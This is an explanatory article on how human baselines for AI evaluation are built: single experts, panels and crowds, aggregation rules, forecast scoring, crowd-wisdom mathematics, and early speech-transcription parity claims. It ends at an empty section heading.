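# Individual experts, expert panels and crowds as the human baseline for AI evaluation

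## Who counts as the human in a human-AI comparison

A human baseline is a human score that evaluators compare with an AI system's score on the same test. Without one, a result of 75% means little, because the test might be trivial or close to impossible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, argues that baselines are usually most useful when they come from experts, since many people treat expert performance as the threshold for high competence.

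Human baselines can also show that a test's questions are answerable. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models interpret data from industrial machines, uses a single expert for this. The expert scored above 0.96 out of 1 on the first two levels, where the best model scored about 0.7, so broken questions can't explain the models' low scores. One expert is enough to show this, but is weak evidence of how AI compares with engineers in general. On the third level, the same expert scored 0.625 and at least one model did better, which might reflect the ability of engineers generally or only of this one.

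### What "human-level" can mean

Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that "super-human" could mean better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than the collective ability of humanity. "Human-level" is ambiguous in the same way, and a system can meet one of these standards years before it meets the next.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, use different human baselines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". The "Levels of AGI" scheme, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises it, ranks systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026),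 in *From AGI to ASI*, set AGI at the median human and say that this matches the "competent" level. The match is loose because the percentiles cover only skilled adults, and on a task such as reading an X-ray, the median adult is far less able than the median adult with the relevant skill.

At the top end, Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, where a group means tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. They judge this "collective" by the best result it could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Nobody can run that baseline, so any claim to have passed it must rest on indirect evidence.

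The meaning of "the best human" varies between comparisons. In chess it once meant Garry Kasparov, the world champion who played IBM's Deep Blue. In *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about text and images, it means a 21-year-old student with experience of algorithm competitions, who averaged 90.48%. The paper states that this is the best result in its experiment, not the best in the world.

A superforecaster is a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, use the word for the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each year of a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, note that "superforecaster-level" in recent studies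 usually refers to the accuracy of several experts' pooled forecast, rather than that of one superforecaster. A system could fall short of that level and still forecast better than most of the experts in the pool.

### Whom to recruit, and how they work

Behind every baseline are three choices: whom to recruit, under what conditions those people work, and how their answers become one number.

Evaluators might recruit a single expert, a panel (a small group chosen for skill) or a crowd (a larger group not chosen for top skill). This choice can matter more than the gap between people and machines. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models judged whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, got about 69% right although English was their first language. Local students who had expertise in English but spoke it as a second language got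 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would beat the crowdworkers' mean accuracy but not the students'. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English did no better than those who didn't (68.5% versus 69.0%).

McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, and how the evaluators recruited them. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives a benchmark 10 out of 15 points if it reports only a human score, and all 15 if it also explains how its creators obtained that score. Others would use the same reference group for every test, such as the representative sample of educated adults in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

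Time limits can change both a human baseline's score and the ranking of the people in it. For *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems from contest to research level, five teams of five people each had about four and a half hours for 79 problems, or roughly three and a half minutes per problem. The best team, made up of mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, attempted 38 problems and solved 30, so it scored 38% on the whole test and 79% on the problems it attempted. A team of PhD holders ranked below the top undergraduate teams, which *Soohak* attributes to a format that rewards fast contest-style solutions. The PhD team might well have beaten the undergraduates with a week per problem.

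The tools available to the human participants differ just as much. Soohak's teams could use search engines and algebra software but no language models. FactoryBench's expert had purpose-built analysis software, because the baseline was meant to show what a competent engineer with normal instruments could extract from the data. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build AI agents for business use, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Because this baseline measures people working with an AI, it is a sensible reference for whether an agent can replace today's engineers but a poor one for what people can do alone.

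Pay affects how much effort human participants make. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which AI systems had overtaken the human scores. Recorded hourly pay for the people behind those scores ranged from $3.60 to $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the AI systems' lead on the worst-paid task, and they worry about inflated claims of progress. In safety testing, McCaslin and colleagues point out, careless or badly equipped participants produce a low baseline, which makes the AI system look more dangerous than it is.

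The last condition is whether people may talk to each other. A panel is independent if its members answer alone and a rule combines their answers, and deliberating if they see or discuss each other's answers. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 10 to 15, and the teams were more accurate in each of four years. This matters for *ForecastBench* (2024), where the superforecasters could read and comment on one another's forecasts.

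### How several answers become one number

For an individual baseline, evaluators score each person separately and then report the mean, a percentile or the best person's result. They can instead combine several people's answers into one before scoring, using an aggregation rule such as a majority vote, median or weighted mean. SuperGLUE mixed the two approaches. Its human score of 80% on one task was an average of individual scores, while its 93.6% on another came from majority votes among five people. The leaderboard listed both simply as human baselines.

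A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Five people, A to E, answer ten short-answer questions.

| Person | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 8 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 7 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 6 |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 6 |
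| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 5 |
| **Number right** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 32 |

Now suppose that a model averages 75% on the same questions.

| Human baseline | Calculation | Human score | Model at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five people | 32 right answers out of 50 | 64% | wins |
| Majority vote | three or more right on Q1–Q7 | 70% | wins |
| Best person | A, with 8 out of 10 | 80% | loses |
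| At least two people solved it | Q1–Q8 | 80% | loses |
| At least one person solved it | Q1–Q9 | 90% | loses |

The last two rows are any-solver scores, which give the share of tasks solved by at least one person, or by at least a stated number of people. The people and the model are the same in every row, but whether the AI beats the humans depends on the row.

Even "majority vote" can be defined in more than one way. Only B and C got question 8 right, but if A, D and E each gave a different wrong answer, the right answer was still the most common one. A rule that picks the most common answer would then score 80%, compared with 70% for a strict majority, and the model would lose instead of win.

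The rows also differ in whether the five people could achieve the score in practice. They could take a vote without knowing the right answers. They couldn't achieve the 90%, because on question 9 four of them disagreed with A and nothing in their answers shows that A was right. Problems whose solutions are easy to check are an exception. The best person's 80% has a similar but milder problem, because A was the best on these ten questions and might not be the best on the next ten.

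An any-solver score is better suited to testing whether humans can do a task at all. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the organizers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, used it this way, keeping a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level.

Soohak shows the same split with real data. The best of the five human teams solved 38% of the problems, and the five teams between them solved 50.6%, a combined score that represents 25 people and over 110 hours of work. Several models beat the best team, but only Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 60.8%, beat the combined score.

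The number of people in a group can also overstate how much information their answers provide. If five people learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, their vote is little more informative than one person's answer. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would provide as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. For five people, it is five if their errors are unrelated and one if their errors are identical. Mellers and colleagues make the same point about forecasters who all look at identical information, writing that it is "as if there is only one forecaster".

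All of these scores depend on what counts as the right answer. This answer key might be a later fact, a laboratory result or the agreement of experts, and it can be wrong. In one SuperGLUE question about what changes an object's motion, Declerck and colleagues found that the key marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false, so a careful reader loses a point. The human score on SQuAD1.1, an early reading test, came from checking one worker's answers against a key made of other workers' answers, which Declerck and colleagues think probably understated human ability.

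### Scoring forecasts

A forecast is a probability, so evaluators can't mark it right or wrong. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. A lower score is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the score for each question as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome.

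If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't, the forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, a useful reference point for knowing nothing. Some studies, including *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), use an older variant that runs from 0 to 2. It doubles the score on yes-or-no questions, so the same two forecasts would average 0.13.

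### The AI side has the same choices

A model can answer a question many times, and developers have to decide which attempts count. The model's 75% in the example may be the average of two runs, one with seven of the ten questions right and the other with eight. Reporting only the better run would give it 80%, tying it with person A.

Best of *k* is the highest score among *k* separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt is either right or wrong, the task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, so this is an any-solver score with one model making every attempt. On Soohak's hardest set of problems, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.4% over three attempts and solved 44.1% of the problems in at least one of them. Developers can also pool different models, much as evaluators pool people. Lee and colleagues cite a study that combined 12 language models and compared them with human forecasters.

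Matching the two sides, by comparing one attempt with one person and a pool of attempts with a pool of people, isn't always the right remedy. McCaslin and colleagues argue that for dangerous capabilities, a model's maximum score may deserve more weight than its mean, because a single answer with dangerous chemical or biological information could do serious harm even if the model rarely produces it.

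## When pooled judgments beat individual ones

A pool of people is often more accurate than most of its members, which makes it a harder baseline for an AI system to beat. The standard example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on 787 guesses of an ox's dressed weight (its weight as meat) at a livestock show in Plymouth. The median guess was only nine pounds off, according to Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*. Stafford explains in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that the guesses varied around the true value, so averaging them removed much of the noise.

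Some pooled judgments are more accurate than a typical member's, while others are no better, and some are worse. The difference depends mostly on whether the members make the same mistakes.

### Why averaging works

Suppose that several people judge a quantity whose true value is *t*. Call each person's judgment *x* and the mean of all the judgments *m*. Each person's error then has two parts, the person's distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

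*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives (*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*). Now average over everyone. The last term disappears, because distances from a mean always sum to zero, and rearranging the rest gives:

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the judgments.

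For example, suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. The variance of the three forecasts is 0.027. The squared error of the mean forecast, 0.7, is the average error minus the variance, or 0.117 − 0.027 = 0.09.

The mean of a set of judgments never scores worse than the individual judgments do on average, however unskilled the people are and however much they copied each other. For a given level of individual accuracy, the mean scores better when the judgments differ more. But it can easily score worse than the best individual, who in this example said 0.9 and scored 0.01.

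When people estimate quantities such as weights and prices, the mean of their guesses is sometimes more accurate than any single guess, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Mannes and colleagues found that many people don't expect this. They described five imaginary forecasters of film attendance, whose errors averaged 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked 96 adults how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. Of these, 67 answered 30, which is right only if all five forecasters err in the same direction. If their errors for one film are +10, −20, +30, −40 and +50, the average forecast is off by 6, while the best forecaster is off by 10.

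Forecasts of yes-or-no events are different. The outcome is 0 or 1, so every forecast is on the same side of it, and on any single question at least one person does as well as the mean. The mean can still come out ahead over several questions if different people do best on different ones:

| | Forecast for an event that happens | Forecast for an event that doesn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
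| First person | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Mean of the two | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

An AI system that scored 0.11 on these questions would beat both people and lose to their average.

### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, covers votes between two answers. If nine people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time. With 25 voters, the majority will be right 85% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

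The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single member when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the nine has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 27% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

Most tests contain both ordinary questions, which most people get right, and trick questions, which most people get wrong, so the best group size may be quite small. Suppose people have an 80% chance of getting each ordinary question right but only a 40% chance on each trick question, and trick questions make up 40% of the test. One person would average 64%. A majority vote of seven people would average 70%, and a vote of 25 would average 66%. A huge crowd would score 60%, worse than one person, because it would get every ordinary question right and every trick question wrong.

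Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute and colleagues found that for either-or decisions, such as which diagnosis fits a patient, groups of around five to seven randomly chosen people are likely to outperform larger ones. Evaluators who expand a majority-vote baseline beyond that size might therefore often make it less accurate.

A large majority isn't always a sign that the answer is right. In *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, Lee and Lee (2017) compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many different forms.

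### Shared errors and the effective number of judges

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent votes, but people rarely err independently. Mind Matters (2020) retells a classroom experiment in which the investment theorist Jack Treynor asked students to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. Their mean guess was 871, very close to the truth. He then advised them to allow for the air space at the top and the jar's thin plastic walls, and the mean rose to 979, an error of 15%. The advice had introduced an error that the students shared, which averaging couldn't remove.

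The effective number of judges measures how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people's errors all have the same variance *v*, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For independent judges, it would be *v* divided by the number of judges. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges would do as well as the group:

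effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between judges | 5 judges | 15 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.54 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their judgments is worth at most 1/*r* independent judgments, so even a modest correlation makes the limit low. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people are worth about as much as three independent ones, and going from 15 people to 100 adds almost nothing.

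The figure of 0.54 comes from a real panel. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors to see which leads more of them to take an action, such as buying something. All 15 had run such tests for at least two years. Each saw screenshots from 50 past tests with statistically significant results, and each version had won half of the tests, so guessing would score 50%.

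The experts scored 48.5%, and their majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. They scored about the same (49.3%) on the answers they were confident about. Yet they agreed with each other much more than chance, with an average kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). By the formula above, the 15 experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges.

Dooskin attributes the failure of the vote to this shared error, but I think that is only part of the explanation. Fifteen independent experts with a 50% chance each would gain nothing from a vote either, because none of them does better than chance. Agreement alone isn't a bad sign, since fifteen perfect experts would agree completely. But high agreement combined with chance accuracy suggests that the experts shared beliefs about what makes a web page work, rather than guessing at random, and that those beliefs didn't predict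 the results.

Fifty tests is a small sample, and the paper's confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 38% to 59%. Dooskin's company also sells an AI product for this task, so it has an interest in a low human score. But the result fits an earlier survey that the paper cites, in which more than 200 practitioners predicted eight A/B tests and averaged 2.3 right, also about chance. An AI system could have beaten a panel of 15 experts here by scoring only a little above chance. Pooling AI judgments can also add little. In the same paper, 16 votes from a language model were worth about two independent ones.

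### Whether people should talk to each other

There is a case for keeping a panel's judgments independent by not letting members see each other's answers, and Lorenz and colleagues made a version of it in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). When people learn what others have guessed, they usually move toward the more common values. If the crowd is biased to begin with, the guesses then cluster more tightly around the wrong answer and the group seems to have reached a consensus, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes.

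Later work suggests that social influence is harmful only under some conditions. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence helped or hurt depended on the distribution of first guesses, together with how far a few people dominated the network.

The best-known evidence for letting forecasters talk to each other is the success of teams in the Good Judgment Project, the university group that won the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's experiments from the first two years, which covered 199 questions about world events. In the first year, the project randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to one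 of two kinds of training or to none. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25.

The more effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates where they could, and watch for overconfidence. Its benefits lasted the whole forecasting year. People who only saw others' forecasts did better than those who worked alone, but not as well as the teams.

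For the second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters into five teams of superforecasters. The table gives that year's average Brier scores, which I have halved to match the 0-to-1 scale. The columns show when in a question's life people made their forecasts.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
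| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". I'm less sure, because the results are averages of individual scores and the argument for independence is about the accuracy of the pool. Seeing other people's forecasts can improve individual scores even if nobody learns anything about the world. If the three people in the earlier example, who forecast 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, see each other's numbers and each move halfway to the mean, their forecasts become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average squared error falls from 0.117 to 0.097, but the mean is still 0.7 and its squared error is still 0.09.

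Teams probably gained more than this, because their members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, which can move the mean itself toward the truth. Members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. But the table can't show how much better a pool of team members was than a pool of people who had worked alone.

The comparison also can't separate the superforecasters' skill from the effect of their teams, because the project selected them instead of assigning them at random. They put in far more effort as well, making 7.8 forecasts per question while everyone else made fewer than two.

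Teams could also be wrong together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters initially put the probability at around 20% and lowered it over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on it, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

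### Extremizing

The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and then "extremized" the result, pushing the pooled probability away from 50%.

The mean of several people's probabilities can be too cautious when each person has evidence the others lack. If three people each start at 50% and then each find a different clue that justifies 70%, their mean is 70%. Someone who had all three clues should be at about 93%, because a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and three independent clues multiply the odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1.

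If all three had found the same clue, 70% would be right and 93% would be badly overconfident. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. One common formula turns a pooled probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *a* = 1 changes nothing and larger values push further from 50%. For a pooled forecast of 70%, *a* = 2 gives 84% and *a* = 3 gives the 93% of the example. Forecasters usually estimate *a* from past questions. A team that has already discussed its evidence should need less extremizing than strangers who worked alone.

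Two evaluators could pool the same human forecasts differently and report different baseline scores. A plain mean or median may understate what the group knew. If the developers of an AI forecaster extremize its answers (push its probabilities closer to 0 or 1) and the evaluators don't extremize the human ones, part of the AI's lead might come from that step.

### Pooling only the best people

Evaluators who know people's past accuracy could use the best person, a subset, or everyone. Relying on the best person is riskier than it seems. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th in forecasting economic growth and 32nd in forecasting inflation.

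Mannes, Soll and Larrick propose ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top three to six. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies, of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The small groups consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the average of everyone. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), recommends about five people, based on simulations and 90 data sets.

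Small groups do well partly because the first few people provide most of the benefit of averaging, as the table of effective judges suggests. Another reason is that a ranking only has to identify the better people, which is much easier than identifying the best one. Soll says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals* that the method is meant for cases with perhaps 30, 40 or 100 opinions to choose from. Many expert baselines in AI evaluation start with fewer people, so selecting among them offers less benefit.

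Skill seems to last longer in some fields than in others. Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters, unlike Sohn, stayed ahead after their first good year, avoiding the expected drop back toward the average two years in a row. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that the choice between an elite crowd and a less accurate one mattered substantially more than the choice between a prediction market and a poll of forecasters. Selection may also help AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best forecasting bots in a 2026 tournament did far better than all 274 bots pooled.

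Forecasters can also be selected for how much they improve the group's forecast, rather than for their individual accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* weighted forecasters this way, using data from 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 events, and the weighted forecasts beat an unweighted average. A mediocre forecaster whose mistakes differ from everyone else's can improve a pool more than a good one who duplicates its existing members.

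### Proven forecasters can be wrong together

People who were accurate on past questions may still share a blind spot on new ones, and forecasts of AI progress are a clear example.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate. They forecast questions related to threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

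| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

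If these were simple yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Four questions on one topic are weak evidence about general skill, though, because errors can be correlated across questions as well as across people. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who got that wrong was likely to miss all of them.

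Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual figure was $7.50. Superforecasters may tend to expect slow change, which would fit the results on both climate technology and AI. That tendency usually improves forecasts, but it would have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

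The panel's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. An AI system could therefore outperform the panel's median and still be no better than that algorithm.

More recent forecasts went wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

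The largest miss was by a crowd of specialists. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. A thousand people who have read the same papers and seen the same decades of slow progress might be only as informative as a few independent judges, and the median of their answers doesn't show this.

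Some crowd forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts of AI benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the survey's forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. These forecasts were short-range, so a shared mistake about the rate of progress had less time to build up.

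Crowds also look reliable on average across many topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, in which events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A crowd's overall record is therefore a poor guide to how strong a baseline it provides on a particular subject.

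### When each baseline is hardest to beat

A single expert is the strongest baseline when the gap in skill is large and the other people tend to make the same mistakes. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where it makes sense to ask for a doctor rather than poll the diners. Suppose an expert's typical error is half the size of an ordinary person's. If ordinary people's errors are independent, the average of five of them beats the expert. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it takes seven. At 0.3, no number of ordinary people is enough, because even an infinite crowd is only as accurate as 3.3 independent judges, and matching the expert takes four.

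A panel is usually harder to beat than one expert when its members have comparable skill, as with two doctors who read the same scan separately. If two judges' errors are independent, their average beats the better judge as long as the weaker one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times. A second expert with different training may therefore make the baseline harder to beat than a slightly better one with the same training as the first.

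A large crowd does best when its members know different things and there is no reliable track record for choosing among them. The guesses in Galton's ox-weighing contest were close to ideal for pooling because they fell on both sides of the true weight. On questions that fool most people, a majority vote is a weaker baseline than one typical person, and adding voters weakens it further.

Discussion matters most for problems whose solutions are easy to check, because a team that talks can then solve every problem that at least one member can solve alone. A vote among the same people would discard a proof that only one of them had found. In mathematics and programming, a team that talks should therefore usually be the hardest human baseline to beat. Forecasts can't be checked in time, so a persuasive member can lead the team to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

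## Speech, translation and reading: early parity claims and who they were measured against

Some of the first claims that AI had reached "human parity" were about transcribing phone calls, translating news and answering questions about short texts. The systems are long obsolete, but the claims are still worth studying because other researchers repeated the comparisons with different people, or with a corrected answer key, and sometimes got a different winner.

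### Transcribing phone calls

The speech claims used a test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set in 2000. It has two parts of about 21,000 words each. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic by phone, while in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Someone who gets one word of a ten-word sentence wrong and leaves out another has an error rate of 20%.

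For years, researchers quoted a human error rate of 4% for speech transcription. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) found that the figure came from a "personal communication" and measured human performance themselves. They added the test recordings to the audio that a commercial vendor transcribed for Microsoft every week, without telling the vendor. One professional transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. The corrected transcripts had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system.

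IBM's researchers thought a human error rate of 5.9% seemed high, so they measured it themselves. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, each transcribed all the calls, and a fourth, more senior one checked the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5%, so IBM concluded that nobody had reached parity yet.

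| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's lead over human transcribers on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) confirm that the difference wasn't statistically significant in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. This is consistent with a claim of parity but not of superiority.

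IBM's human baseline of 5.1% is the error rate of its best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo point out that IBM chose this transcriber using results from the test itself, which slightly favors the humans. After the senior transcriber's corrections, the three transcripts had error rates of 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2%. IBM's system would also have lost to their mean of 5.3%, but it would have beaten the uncorrected mean of 5.7%. Whether it had reached parity with the average transcriber therefore depended on those corrections.

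The two human scores for CallHome are much further apart, at 11.3% and 6.8%. Most of the difference comes from words that Microsoft's vendor missed. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better because they could hear the entire conversation, while the vendor got short clips of one speaker at a time. Microsoft's system got the same clips, but the 2016 system couldn't have used the missing context, which helps people with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking.

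Microsoft also compared a group of models with a single human transcript. Its system combined several models whose individual error rates on Switchboard ranged from 6.4% to 7.7%, so even the best one would have made more errors than the vendor. Nobody combined the human transcripts in the same way. IBM had three transcripts of every call and could have merged them with a word-by-word vote, which might have produced an error rate below 5.1%. Stolcke and Droppo mention other ways to improve the human score, such as hiring more transcribers or letting them confer, and ask how much human effort should be allowed.

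Microsoft's next system reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. By then the company's researchers were more careful about what "human" meant. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, conclude that human performance "falls within a range depending on the level of effort expended". An earlier study of similar calls had found error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. A later version of the 2016 paper replaces "Achieving" with "Toward" in its title, which became *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

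In 2021, IBM's system beat the company's best transcriber on Switchboard and tied on CallHome. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) advise caution about the Switchboard result because they had tuned some settings on the test data, the human error rate might be an overestimate, and most of the test's speakers also appear in the training data.

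The overlap in speakers may matter less than it seems. Microsoft's 2016 system made more errors on the four Switchboard speakers it hadn't trained on (7.5%, compared with 5.9% for the others), but Stolcke and Droppo found nearly the same gap for the human transcribers (7.7% and 6.0%). Those four speakers were probably harder to understand, although four is a very small sample.

### Errors in the reference transcript

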